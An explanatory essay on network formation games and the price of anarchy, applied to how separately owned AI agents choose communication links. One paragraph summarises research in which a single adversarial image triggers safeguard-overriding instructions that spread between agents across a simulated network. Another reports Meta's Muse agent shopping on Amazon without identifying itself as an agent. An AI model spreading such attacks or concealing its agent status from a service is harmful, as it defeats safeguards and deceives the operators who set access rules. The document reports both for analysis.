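# Do network formation games predict how self-interested AI agents connect? Best-response dynamics and the price of anarchy

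## Separately owned AI agents and the game of choosing links

A network formation game is a mathematical model of who connects to whom. Each player chooses links to other players, gives up something for each link, and gains or loses depending on the network that results from everyone's choices. Economists and computer scientists developed these games to explain things like friendships, trade ties and the growth of the internet. The same questions now arise for AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that send and receive messages and act on them. When different firms own the agents, no one designs the whole network. Each owner decides which links to open, and these decisions together determine the communication topology, the graph of who can exchange messages with whom.

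Online advertising is a fairly clear example. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes publishers' seller agents that answer deal proposals and advertising agencies' buyer agents that look for deals. A2A, which Google announced in April 2025, is an open standard for communication between agents from different makers. The buyer's agent fetches the seller's "agent card", a file that lists what that agent offers and how to log in. It then authenticates itself and sends a message, and the seller's agent answers, opens a task or rejects the request. An owner need not show its card to everyone, since A2A Protocol's *agent discovery* also allows owners to use company catalogues or give the details directly to particular clients.

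Owners do refuse each other. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, from shopping in its store, after first asking Meta to remove the site from Muse entirely, as Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported. Amazon's view, which Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf*, quotes, is that outside applications should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Other firms went the opposite way. Two weeks later Shopify, Stripe and Walmart were among the partners of Meta and Sierra, a maker of customer-service agents, in a new standard called the Personal Agent Protocol. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, explains that each business picks the way in: its website, its programming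 interfaces or an agent of its own. (Muse was using Amazon's web pages and not talking to an Amazon agent, so this is a link in a loose sense. The decision has the same form.)

An announced link may also fail to work. By November every Shopify store was due to publish the protocol's file automatically. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, reports that the four files checked, from three Shopify stores and the company Mercury, all followed version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 cannot use.

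Buzz, an assistant that the cloud data company Eon built out of several specialist agents, has a single owner. When three of the agents had to move out of the main program, Eon's engineers put them behind A2A, as they recount in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. The technology is the same as in the advertising case, but one designer can choose Buzz's entire graph, or have software search for the best one, and can accept a link that burdens one specialist because it helps the assistant as a whole. A publisher won't accept a burdensome link to help an advertising agency unless it gets something back.

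### Why the pattern of links matters

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, list network effects among seven factors that can make a group of agents fail. They expect networks of AI agents to be faster than networks of people, larger because software is easy to copy, and denser because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner. They worry that an agent can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm across the network.

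One reason is that errors accumulate as information passes from agent to agent. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles and answered the questions after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. At a constant rate, that is a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. Both models are long out of date, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the damage still depends on the number of steps between two agents, which the topology determines.

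Short routes can also spread attacks quickly. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and co-authors (2024), who placed one adversarial image in a simulated network of up to a million agents. The image triggered instructions that override a model's safeguards, and these spread through routine exchanges between agents. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. So an owner who adds links to get useful information quickly and intact also accepts some risk that attacks will arrive the same way.

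Links also have a cost. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), handing work between agents on different frameworks took custom code for every new pairing before A2A. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so connecting them all could mean 45 pieces of custom work. A common standard removes much of that expense, though owners still pay for message traffic and for checking what arrives. Cheaper links may change the network abruptly. Hammond and colleagues suggest that as trade between AIs replaces more expensive trade between humans, many new connections between buyers and sellers could appear, and that such a gradual change can tip a whole network into different behaviour.

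A map of links leaves out the flaws that agents share through their underlying models. Many agents run on a small number of these models, so two agents that never exchange a message can still fail on the same day, whichever partners their owners choose.

Hammond and colleagues treat network effects as largely independent of the agents' precise incentives. Network formation games include those incentives. An owner deciding whether to open a link weighs what it gains against what it gives up, and has no particular reason to consider how the link affects others two steps away.

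### The terms of the game

A *player* is whoever chooses links and bears the consequences. Here, each player is a designer together with its agent. The designer is the person or organisation that owns the agent and sets its objective and its rules for linking, and the agent carries out those rules. Meta and its agent Muse, for example, are one player. A *link* is a standing ability to exchange messages, such as a login that a publisher's agent accepts from an agency's agent. A player's *payoff* is the benefits it gets from the resulting network minus the costs. For the publisher, this is the margin on the deals that arrive minus the expense of handling them. Many models count only costs, so a lower total is better.

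One side can open a *unilateral link* alone, as when an agent reads a card on the open web. A *bilateral link* needs the consent of both sides, as when the seller's agent must accept the buyer's login before any work starts. The two sides may disagree about which kind applies. Deutscher reports that Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an agent when it made purchases. In the game's terms, Muse was opening links unilaterally and Amazon was claiming the right to refuse them. The Personal Agent Protocol site describes companies trying to detect agents while agents try to avoid detection. It proposes explicit permission as a solution, with the company deciding "which personal agents to allow" and users deciding what their agent may do for them.

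To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose four firms, A, B, C and D, each own one agent. Any firm can open a link alone at a cost of 3, and messages then travel both ways. Each firm also bears a cost of 1 for every step between its agent and each of the other three. If its agent cannot reach one of the others, the firm's cost is infinite.

| Network | Who pays for which link | A | B | C | D | Total |
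|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A–B–C–D | A pays for A–B, B for B–C, C for C–D | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 29 |
| Star around C | A pays for A–C, B for B–C, C for C–D | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 27 |
| Chain A–B–C–D | B pays for A–B and B–C, C for C–D | 6 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 29 |

In the top row, A's cost is 9, made up of 3 for its link and 1 + 2 + 3 for its distances. A's *best response*, the choice of links that minimizes its cost given everyone else's current links, is to drop B and connect to C, which lowers its cost to 8. The result is the *star* in the middle row, in which one hub is linked to every other player. In *best-response dynamics*, players repeatedly make switches like this one. Here the process stops after one move because no player in the star can lower its cost by changing its own links. A's move also raises B's cost from 7 to 8, although B has not changed its own links.

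A network in which no player gains by changing its own links alone is a *Nash equilibrium*. The star is one, and so is the chain in the bottom row. A pays for nothing in that chain, and a new link would cost it 3 but shorten its distances by only 2, so A doesn't add one. The two chains have the same links and differ only in who pays for one of them, but only the bottom one is stable, so the links alone don't show whether a network is an equilibrium.

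The *social optimum* is the network with the lowest total cost over all players, here the star at 27. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the social optimum. At this link price, no network with a closed loop is an equilibrium, because whoever pays for a link in the loop saves 3 by cutting it and loses at most 2 in distance. That leaves chains and stars. The worst equilibrium is therefore the stable chain, and the price of anarchy is 29/27, or about 1.07. The *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Here that is the star, so the ratio is exactly 1. Self-interested firms can therefore reach the social optimum, but they can also end up in the more expensive chain.

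Nash equilibrium is a poor test when links need consent. Suppose a buyer and a seller would each gain 2 from a link, but each refuses all requests. Neither can create the link by asking alone, so "no link" is a Nash equilibrium, even though the two owners could simply talk and agree to connect. *Pairwise stability* avoids this problem by requiring that no player gains by cutting a link, and that no unlinked pair could add a link that helps one side without hurting the other. The missing link between buyer and seller fails the second requirement. However, pairwise stability considers only one link at a time, so a network can pass even if some player would gain by cutting two links at once.

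### Three predictions that can fail separately

To ask whether these games predict how AI agents connect is really to ask about settling, shape and cost.

One prediction is that owners who keep improving their own links will reach a network that none of them wants to change. Researchers could test this by holding tasks and prices fixed and checking whether owners stop changing their links. They would also need to check that no owner could gain by changing its own links, because a firm that wrote its list of permitted partners a year ago and forgot about it also makes no changes.

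The shape prediction is that the network will take a certain form given the cost of links, such as a star or a *complete network*, in which every pair has a link. Testing this prediction requires specifying the payoffs before looking at the network, because payoffs chosen afterward can be made to fit any set of links. For example, Amazon's refusal of Muse fits a game in which the link exposes customer data, but it fits equally well a game about who keeps the customer relationship, which is how Bishop frames the wider fight.

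The cost prediction is that the network's total cost stays within a stated factor of the social optimum. Testing it requires measuring or estimating the costs of links and delays, and the factor has to be small enough that data could contradict the prediction. Almost any data would be consistent with a guarantee that the network costs at most fifty times the optimum.

A network might settle into a form that nobody predicted. It might keep changing indefinitely yet remain efficient at every moment, and the price of anarchy would not measure that efficiency because it describes only equilibria. It might even form the predicted star but be far less efficient than the model allows, because the model doesn't account for the hub slowing down under load.

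*Preferential attachment* is a much simpler model in which new links tend to go to nodes that already have many. It needs no payoffs and no calculation by anyone. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) looks for this tendency among language-model agents that form their own network. (Hammond and colleagues use the phrase differently, for AI systems that prefer dealing with other AI systems over people.) Both models produce hubs, so finding a hub does not favour the game over preferential attachment. If a fifth firm joins the star in the example, the game predicts that it will connect to C. Preferential attachment in its usual form gives C a probability of one half, because C holds three of the six link ends, and gives the other three firms one sixth each. A few newcomers would not be enough to distinguish the two models with much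 confidence.

Changing the price of a link would distinguish the game from preferential attachment much better. If the price falls from 3 to 0.5, the game predicts that every unlinked pair will connect, because a new link saves at least 1 and costs only 0.5. The star should therefore become a complete network. Preferential attachment doesn't include a price, so its prediction would not change.

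## Which networks are stable when links are costly

In the last example, each of the four firms could open a link alone, and whichever firm opened it paid for it. Changing either rule changes which networks are stable, even when the benefits stay the same. The two models that founded this field in economics differ on both rules. In *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996), both players must agree to a link, and both pay for it. In *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (Bala and Goyal, 2000), one player can open a link without the other's consent, and only that player pays. In both models, a player also benefits from its partners' partners.

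### When both sides must agree

In Jackson and Wolinsky's *connections model*, a player gets δ from each direct partner, where δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1. It gets δ² from each player two steps away, δ³ from each player three steps away and so on, and nothing from players it cannot reach. It pays c for each of its own links, and so does the partner at the other end. Player i's payoff is therefore

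(sum of δ^d(i,j) over all other players j) − c × (number of i's links),

where d(i,j) is the number of steps on the shortest route between i and j.

A direct link between two players who are two steps apart raises the benefit each gets from the other from δ² to δ. If the link cost c is below δ − δ², every such pair gains by linking, so the complete network is both the social optimum and the only pairwise stable network. Above that threshold, such a link costs more than it gains, and the star becomes the optimum. A star joins N players with N − 1 links, the fewest possible, and puts no two players more than two steps apart. It remains the optimum until c reaches δ + (N − 2)δ²/2. Above that, the star's links cost more than the benefits they provide, and the empty network is optimal.

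Each link to an outer player gives the hub a benefit of δ and costs it c. The link brings no indirect benefits, because outer players have no other links. Once c exceeds δ, the hub gains by cutting its links, although the star remains the social optimum over a wide range of higher costs.

| Cost to each side, c | The same range for six players and δ = 0.8 | Social optimum | Is the optimum pairwise stable? |
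|---|---|---|---|
| Below δ − δ² | Below 0.16 | Complete network | Yes, and no other network is |
| From δ − δ² to δ | 0.16 to 0.8 | Star | Yes, but other networks may be too |
| From δ to δ + (N − 2)δ²/2 | 0.8 to 2.08 | Star | No |
| Above δ + (N − 2)δ²/2 | Above 2.08 | Empty network | Yes |

Suppose six separately owned agents face δ = 0.8 and c = 1. In a star, each outer agent gets 0.8 from the hub and 0.64 from each of the four other outer agents, minus 1 for its link, which leaves 2.36. The hub gets 5 × 0.8 minus 5 for its links, which leaves −1. The total is 10.8, and no network has a higher total. But the hub gains 0.2 from each link it cuts, so the star is not stable. The empty network is stable because everyone gets 0, and two agents who linked would each get 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

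A chain or a ring would let the agents connect without a hub, but neither is stable. In a chain of six, the two end agents get 1.69 each, their neighbours 1.16 and the middle two 1.39, so all six prefer the chain to the empty network. But an end agent's neighbour gets a benefit of only 0.8 from the link between them, against a link cost of 1, so it gains 0.2 by cutting the link. It is then at the end of a chain of five, and its remaining neighbour has the same reason to cut it off. This repeats until no links remain. In a ring of six, any agent can raise its payoff from 1.39 to 1.69 by cutting one link, which turns the ring into a chain that then loses its links in the same way. At these values, only the empty network is pairwise stable. *A Survey of Models of Network Formation* (Jackson, 2003) gives a four-player version of this result, in which everyone would be better off in a chain but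 only the empty network is stable.

The agent who makes the first cut is arguably being short-sighted, since it will be cut off itself a moment later. Pairwise stability ignores such replies. Jackson considers ignoring them reasonable for large networks, where players can hardly predict how others will react, but less so for small ones where the players know each other well. Six firms that deal with each other regularly might well keep the chain going.

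Gilles (2019) concludes that when links are costly and need mutual consent, rational players who start with no links are unlikely to form any.

Larger networks can be stable when a link costs more than δ, but they then have more links than is efficient. Each connected player must have at least two links, since a link to someone with no other links isn't worth its cost. Jackson and Wolinsky give an example with 16 players, δ = 0.9 and c = 1. Four players form the corners of a tetrahedron, and two more sit along each of its six edges. This network has 18 links where a star would need 15, and its total payoff is about 140 where the star's would be about 167. It is stable because every link gives both players useful access to others beyond their partner. The star is not stable because each of the hub's links reaches only one player.

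### Paying the hub

The hub in the six-agent star loses 0.2 per link, and each outer agent gains 2.36. If each outer agent pays the hub a fee between 0.2 and 2.36, both are better off than they would be without the link. With a fee of 0.5, for example, the hub gets 1.5 and each outer agent gets 1.86, while the total stays at 10.8. The outer agents have no reason to link directly to each other, because such a link would cost each of them 1 and bring each only 0.16.

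The fee makes the star stable once it exists, but it doesn't give the first outer agent a reason to connect, since that agent would get −0.2 even if the hub charged it nothing. With two outer agents, each gets 0.44 before the fee, enough to pay the hub slightly more than 0.2 and keep the rest. For the star to form, at least two outer agents must therefore join at about the same time, or some agent must accept a temporary loss.

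Which networks are stable also depends on what payments the players can arrange. In *The formation of networks with transfers among players*, Bloch and Jackson compare games in which players can pay only their direct partners with games in which they can also subsidise other players' links. They also vary whether a payment may depend on the whole network or only on the link concerned, and whether players may pay others not to form a link. If payments may depend on the whole network, the social optimum can always be an equilibrium. For example, an outer agent could promise a fee that falls due only once another outer agent has joined, which reduces the risk of going first. However, the result shows only that suitable promises exist, and the owners would still have to find and trust them.

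So far, the fee could be anything between 0.2 and 2.36, and bargaining over it can itself distort the network. Jackson and Wolinsky analyze a three-player case in which both players on a link gain equally from it. In a star, each outer player then pays the hub δ²/3, or about 0.21 when δ is 0.8. When c is between 0.16 and 0.37, the outer players link to each other to avoid this fee, and the triangle becomes the only stable network even though the star has a higher total payoff. Payments can make a star stable at higher link costs, but here they break up a star that would have been stable without them.

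Middlemen's fees can also create a hub. In *Structural holes in social networks*, Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005) study a setting in which each pair of players produces a gain by dealing with each other, and any players in between take a share. Rings break up in this setting, and the only equilibrium with any links is a star.

The six-agent example also assumes that the hub relays messages for free. In Johari et al. (2006), every node bears a cost proportional to the traffic through it and tries to reduce that traffic or get compensation for it. A hub relays for every pair of outer agents, so it serves 10 pairs in a star of six and 4,851 in a star of a hundred. If each pair costs the hub r, the lowest acceptable fee per outer agent rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 2r with six agents and to 0.2 + 49r with a hundred, so a fee that was adequate in a small network may be too low once the network grows.

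Jackson and Wolinsky prove that no way of dividing the gains always makes the optimum stable if it meets two conditions that look fairly mild. Players in identical positions must receive identical amounts, and each connected group must keep exactly what it produces. Jackson illustrates the proof with three players. Any single link produces 1, any two links produce 13/12, and all three produce 1, so two links are best. The player in the middle needs at least 1/2, because it could cut one link and take half of what the remaining link produces. The players at the ends need at least 1/3 each, because they could link to each other and each take a third of what the complete network produces. These minimums add up to 14/12, but the two links produce only 13/12.

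An equal split among all players, whether or not they have links, solves the problem because each player then wants the highest total. Eon effectively applies this rule when it arranges the specialists inside Buzz, since it owns all of them. Separate owners are unlikely to keep this rule for long because, as Jackson points out, a group that produces more than it receives would gain by leaving.

### When one side can open a link alone

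In Bala and Goyal's basic model, reaching another player is worth V however many steps away that player is, and whoever opens a link pays c. In the *one-way flow* version, information travels only to the player who opened the link, as when an agent reads a file that another agent has published. In the *two-way flow* version, it travels in both directions, as on a phone call that one side pays for.

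*Self-Organization in Communication Networks* (Bala and Goyal, 1996), an earlier working paper, analyses one-way flow in detail. The social optimum is a cycle when c is below (N − 1)V. Each player reads the next one round the ring and so receives everyone's information by forming only one link. With six players, this takes six links rather than the ten a star would need, since the hub and each of the other five players would have to read each other.

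Nash equilibrium alone predicts very little here. When c is below V, every network that connects everyone without a superfluous link is an equilibrium. Bala and Goyal count 5 such networks for three players, 58 for four, 1,069 for five and more than 20,000 for six. Most of them are precarious, though. In the star, for example, an outer player could switch from reading the hub to reading another outer player without gaining or losing anything, because either link costs c and brings the same information.

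A *strict equilibrium* rules out such ties by requiring that any change would leave the player who makes it worse off. The cycle passes this test. Nobody else reads the player next in line, so whoever stopped reading it would lose its information. The strict equilibria are

- the cycle alone, if c is below V
- the cycle and the empty network, if c is between V and (N − 1)V
- the empty network alone, if c is higher still.

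Six players can form a cycle in 120 orders, so the theory predicts the network's shape but not which players link to each other. Bala and Goyal also prove that best-response dynamics with some inertia end in one of these networks.

With two-way flow the strict equilibrium is a star in which the hub pays for every link, or else the empty network. To see why, suppose that A pays for a link to B, and that B also has a link with C. A could pay for a link to C instead and still reach B through C, so A is indifferent and the equilibrium is not strict. Any player who receives a link must therefore have no other links, and the only connected network that fits this description is a star whose hub opened all of them. The hub keeps paying only if c is below V. Above that, the empty network is the only strict equilibrium. (It's a strange sort of hub. It pays for everything and receives no more information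 than anyone else, so every owner would prefer some other owner to take the job.)

This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that benefits do not decay as they pass through the network. De Jaegher and Kamphorst (2009), in *Two-way Flow Networks with Small Decay*, find that even slight decay makes many more network shapes possible in equilibrium. The six-agent example shows one reason. With δ = 0.8, an outer agent receives 3.36 by linking to the hub but only 2.98 by linking to another outer agent. Because these two options are no longer tied, a star in which the outer agents sponsor the links can be a strict equilibrium.

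The cycle has a similar weakness in large groups. If each step loses 1% of the information, an agent in a cycle of a hundred receives only 37% of what the farthest agent knew. When Bala and Goyal added this kind of loss to their simulations, they typically got small cycles linked to one another.

Stars in which the outer players form the links also appear in Galeotti and Goyal (2010), but for a different reason. Players in this model can gather information themselves or get it from others, and one player's information can replace another's. The resulting networks have one or a few hubs, and the remaining players link to them.

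All of these one-sided models assume that the other side consents to the link, as Gilles observes. That assumption fits an agent reading a public agent card, but not Muse shopping at Amazon.

### The same six agents under other rules

To show how much the rules matter, we keep δ at 0.8 and set the total cost of each link to 2, which is what the pair paid in the example above.

| Who pays the 2 | Who must agree | What a link carries | Stable networks |
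|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays 1 | Both sides | Benefits in both directions, including from partners' partners | Only the empty network |
| Each side pays 1, and outer agents pay the hub a fee between 0.2 and 2.36 | Both sides | The same | The star, and also the empty network |
| The opener pays 2 | Only the opener | The same | A star that the outer agents pay for, and also the empty network |
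| The opener pays 2 | Only the opener | Benefits to the opener only, including from partners' partners | The cycle, and also the empty network |
| Each side pays 1 | Both sides | Benefits from direct partners only | Only the empty network |

The two stars in the table have the same links and the same total payoff of 10.8. When an outer agent pays a link's full cost of 2, it covers the hub's share of 1 as well as its own, which is equivalent to paying the hub a fee of 1. A rule about who pays can therefore have the same effect as a negotiated payment. The empty network is also stable under the rules that make each star or the cycle stable, so even a correct account of the rules may leave two very different predictions.

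In the last row, no fee can help, because a link gives its two players a total benefit of 1.6 and costs them a total of 2. If each player's cost fell below 0.8, every pair would link, and the complete network would also be the social optimum. There is never a reason to form a star, and stability and efficiency no longer conflict, because a link now affects only the two players who agree to it.

The conflict returns if a new link harms existing partners. Jackson and Wolinsky show this with a model of researchers who divide their time equally among joint projects. Four researchers working in two separate pairs each get a payoff of 3, which is the optimum. If one from each pair starts a project together, those two get 3.25 each, and their original partners drop to 2. The original partners then want more projects too. Once all four work with each other, each gets about 2.33, and nobody gains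 by dropping a project. An AI agent with limited capacity to handle requests could likewise harm its existing partners by adding new ones.

The advertising agents are probably more like the researchers than the players in the connections model. When a publisher's agent accepts an agency's login, the agency can reach that publisher's advertising space, but the agent doesn't ordinarily pass the agency's messages on to other agencies or publishers. If that is right, an agency has little reason to value a publisher's other links and some reason to worry that they will slow the publisher's replies.

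## The price of anarchy in network creation games

Economists built the connections model and its relatives mainly to find out which networks are stable. Computer scientists then asked how much more a stable network can cost than the best one. Most of their answers concern the *network creation game*, which Fabrikant and four co-authors introduced in 2003. Each of n players can open links alone at a price of α (alpha) per link, and messages then travel both ways. A player's cost is

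α × (number of links it pays for) + (sum of its distances to all other players).

The four firms in the first example were playing this game with α = 3.

A player who is cut off from any other has infinite cost, so the empty network, which was often stable in the connections model, is never an equilibrium here. The game also assumes that every player needs to reach every other player and cares equally about all of them. This is reasonable for machines on the internet but a poor fit for an advertising agency that needs only a few publishers. The price of anarchy also adds up all players' costs as if they were in the same unit, which is harder to defend when the agents' owners want different things.

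### Similar costs, very different networks

Suppose there are six agents and α is 1.5. A star has five links, which cost 7.5, and its distances add up to 50, so the total is 57.5. The complete network has 15 links, which cost 22.5, and its distances add up to 30, so the total is 52.5. The complete network is the social optimum, but it is not an equilibrium, because whoever pays for a link can cut it, save 1.5 and lose only 1 in distance. The star is an equilibrium because an outer agent would pay 1.5 for a new link and save only 1 in distance, and cutting any link would disconnect an agent.

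The star is also the worst equilibrium. If two agents were three or more steps apart, either of them would gain by opening a link, since it would save at least 2. In an equilibrium, everyone is therefore within two steps of everyone else. The total cost of any such network is

2n(n − 1) + (α − 2)m,

where m is the number of links. For these six agents, that is 60 − m/2. Fewer links mean a higher cost, and no connected network has fewer than five. The price of anarchy is therefore 57.5/52.5, or about 1.10.

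The star, with 5 links, and the complete network, with 15, thus differ in cost by less than 10%. If the star's hub fails, none of the other five agents can reach each other. In the complete network, any four agents can fail and the remaining two can still communicate. With 1,000 agents at the same price, the star has 999 links and the complete network has 499,500, yet the star costs only 14% more. *Local Connection Game* (2024), a set of lecture slides, shows that the ratio of the star's cost to the complete network's stays below 4/3 for all prices between 1 and 2.

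Even a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't determine the network's shape. With five agents and α = 2, a star and a ring in which each agent pays for one link are both equilibria, and both have the lowest possible total cost, 40.

The same thing happens in large networks at higher link prices. *On Nash Equilibria for a Network Creation Game*, by Albers, Eilts and colleagues, constructs equilibria from finite geometry. The players are the points and lines of a finite plane. Each point is linked to every line through it, and each line is linked to every line parallel to it. Everyone is within two steps of everyone else, so a new link reduces a player's total distance to the others by only 1. Any two players also have only one shortest route between them, so cutting a link lengthens many routes at once.

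With 253 players and α = 10, this network has 2,112 links where a star would have 252, but its total cost is only about 11% higher. With 20,503 players and the same α, it has 76 times as many links as a star and costs 1.5% more. The distances between hundreds of millions of pairs dominate the total cost, so the number of links has little effect on it. Researchers who found that a network of AI agents cost within a few percent of the optimum would still not know whether it had a hub, or how many agents could fail before it broke apart.

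### How far apart can players be?

Fabrikant and co-authors proved that the price of anarchy is at most proportional to the square root of α by limiting how far apart two players can be in an equilibrium. Suppose u and v are 2k steps apart. If u opened a link to v, it would come 2k − 1 steps closer to v, 2k − 3 steps closer to the player just before v on the route, and so on down to 1. These savings add up to k². Since u has not opened the link, k² can't exceed α. At α = 100, for example, no two players are more than 21 steps apart.

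This limit on distance also limits cost. *The Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games* (Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2012) shows in a lemma that if some player in an equilibrium can reach everyone within d steps, the network costs at most d + 1 times the optimum. Most later work on the game therefore tries to show that distances in equilibrium networks are short.

Albers and colleagues found that the price of anarchy stays below a constant when α is at most proportional to √n, and also when α is at least about 12n log n. Between these ranges, their bound peaks at α = n, where it is proportional to the cube root of n.

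Demaine and colleagues then proved much smaller constant bounds for low link costs. In an equilibrium with 10,000 players and α = 50, for example, a player u reaches everyone more than two steps away through gateways, the players exactly two steps away. No gateway can have more than 50 players behind it, counting itself, or u would link to it directly. At least half of all players are normally more than two steps away, so u must have at least 100 players within two steps. If some player v were six steps from u, a link to u would bring v at least one step closer to each of those 100 players. This would save v more than the link's cost of 50, so everyone must be within five steps of u, and the price of anarchy is at most 6. The argument works whenever α is below √(n/2).

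When links cost more, Demaine and colleagues apply this kind of argument repeatedly. If every player has at least Y others within k links, then every player has at least Y × n/α others within about 3k links, until some neighbourhood covers half the network. When α is below n^(1−ε), for some fixed ε above 0, each repetition multiplies the size of the neighbourhood by more than n^ε. About 1/ε repetitions are therefore enough to reach half the network, however large n is.

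The resulting bound is a constant, but it can be very large. When 1/ε is a whole number, the bound is 4.667 × 3^(1/ε) + 8, which is about 275,600 at ε = 0.1. With a million players and α just under n^0.9, the older square-root argument limits the ratio to about 1,000. A constant bound on the price of anarchy may therefore give no useful guarantee for a network of any realistic size.

The method works worst when α is close to n, because the factor n/α is then about 1 and gives no growth in the neighbourhoods. A variant still gives a bound of 2^O(√log n), which grows without limit but more slowly than any power of n. Demaine and colleagues remark that α near n is perhaps the most interesting range. A link there costs about as much as one extra step to every other player, so neither cost dominates.

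### Expensive links and the tree conjecture

A *tree* is a connected network with no loops, such as a star or a chain. Fabrikant and co-authors proved that any tree equilibrium costs at most five times as much as a star. They found almost only trees in their experiments, and conjectured that above some fixed link price, all equilibria are trees, except fragile ones that players can leave through a series of moves that cost them nothing. Albers and colleagues disproved this with their finite-plane networks, which contain loops and can be equilibria at arbitrarily high link prices if they are large enough. The revised *tree conjecture* is that every equilibrium is a tree once the link price α exceeds the number of players n.

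Mihalák and Schlegel were the first to prove this for prices above a fixed multiple of n, which was 273n. Àlvarez and Messegué (2018) explain the method in *On the Constant Price of Anarchy Conjecture*. If an equilibrium has a part with loops, the proof bounds the average number of links per player in that part. Long chains of players with two links each are unstable, so the average must be noticeably above 2. But the part can't have many more links than a tree needs, because a player who pays for two extra links would do better to replace both with one link to the most central player. In a later version of the proof, the average has to be at least 2 + 1/16 and at most 2 + 4n/(α − n), which is impossible once α exceeds 65n.

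Àlvarez and Messegué lowered the bound from 65n to 17n, and *On the Tree Conjecture for the Network Creation Game* (Bilò and Lenzner, 2017) lowered it to 4n − 13. *An Improved Bound for the Tree Conjecture in Network Creation Games* (Dippel and Vetta, 2021) reached 3n − 3, and *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture* (Dippel and Vetta, 2023) reached 2n.

The proof for α above 2n starts from the shortest loop in a supposed equilibrium. At these prices, each player on the loop must be paying for exactly one of its links. At least one of them needs its link to reach no more than half of all players. If it cut the link, its routes to those players would lengthen by at most the length of the loop minus 2, because it could go round the other way. Since it keeps the link, the loop must have at least 2α/n + 2 players, which means at least seven when α is above 2n. Dippel and Vetta combine this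 with several other possible link changes to show that each link outside a certain tree would have to add more than 2 to the total number of link ends. This is impossible because a link has only two ends, so the loop can't exist.

The conjecture remains open for α between n and 2n. It can't extend much below n, since some equilibria contain cycles at α = n − 3.

The price of anarchy is known to be constant over a wider range than this. Àlvarez and Messegué prove that it is constant whenever α exceeds (1 + ε)n for some fixed ε above 0, because an equilibrium network that contains a cycle can't be very spread out at those values of α. Published results rule out unbounded growth except when α is close to n, roughly from n^(1−ε) to (1 + ε)n. Demaine and colleagues conjecture that the ratio is constant there too. *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation* (Gawendowicz, Lenzner and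 Weyand, 2025) still gives 2^O(√log n) as the best general bound.

For 1,000 players, the explicit bounds are as follows.

| Link price α | The price of anarchy is at most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | Only the complete network is stable |
| 1 to 2 | 4/3 | Everyone is within two steps |
| 2 to 7.9 | 4 | Some player is within three steps of everyone |
| 7.9 to 22.3 | 6 | Everyone is within five steps |
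| 22.3 to 2,000 | 2√α + 2, which rises from about 11 to 91 | The square-root argument |
| Above 2,000 | 5 | Every equilibrium is a tree |
| Above 120,000 | 1.5 | A sharper bound for trees by Albers and colleagues |

The guarantees are fairly informative when link costs are low or high, but weak in between. An owner who doesn't know what a link costs relative to delay can't tell which row applies. The bounds are upper limits, so actual equilibria may have much lower total costs. For example, for any fixed α above 2 that isn't a whole number, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of players grows.

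### When only the farthest player matters

Demaine and colleagues also introduced a version in which a player's cost is α per link plus its distance to the farthest player, rather than the sum of its distances to all players. This suits an agent that must wait for the slowest reply before it can act.

When α is at least n, the price of anarchy in this max version is at most 2. A loop has at most n links, so cutting one of them adds at most n − 2 to a player's distance from the farthest player. That is less than α, so the player paying for the link would gain by cutting it. Every equilibrium is therefore a tree, and at these prices its links cost at least as much in total as the distances. Mihalák and Schlegel later showed that α above 129 rules out loops in equilibrium for any number of players, and that the price of anarchy is then constant.

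For cheaper links, it was unclear whether the ratio had any upper limit. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT Astra found a proof that the ratio has no upper limit when α is 1, and Schlegel published it. The proof constructs ever larger equilibria in which everyone is far from someone, yet nobody can gain by buying a shortcut.

The case with 59,280 players is built from the 1,482 ordered pairs of different letters in a 39-letter alphabet. A move either changes the second letter of a pair or swaps the two letters. Getting from one pair to another usually takes exactly three moves, for example from AB to AC, then CA, then CD. Nearly all pairs are therefore equally far from any given pair. Lavrov, Loh and Messegué had earlier shown that graphs with much longer distances can also have this property.

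Each pair next gets a red and a blue copy, and every move also changes the colour, so red AB has a link to blue AC but not to red AC. This gives 2,964 players and 56,316 links. Finally, an extra player goes in the middle of each link and pays for both halves. This brings the total to 59,280 players, each eight steps from the player farthest from it.

A player who stands for a pair buys no links and has a cost of 8. Buying one link to a player of the other colour would bring its farthest player one step closer, but the link costs exactly what it saves. Buying several links is no better, because each brings only a small share of the network much closer. A middle player pays 2 for its links and 8 for distance. Replacing its two links with a single well-chosen one would put its farthest player nine steps away, so its cost would still be 10. So no player gains by changing its links.

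In a star, almost every player is two steps from the farthest player, and there is about one link per player, so the total is about 3 per player. In this equilibrium, the distances alone add up to 8 per player, so the ratio of its total to the star's is more than 8/3. Including the links brings the ratio to about 3.3.

The ratio grows without limit, but slowly. The next case, with longer words and a larger alphabet, guarantees a ratio above 16/3, twice the previous guarantee, but it needs about 120 million players, roughly 2,000 times as many. In general, the guaranteed ratio is roughly 2^√(log₂ n), ignoring smaller factors, and an upper bound of the same form shows that the ratio can't grow much faster.

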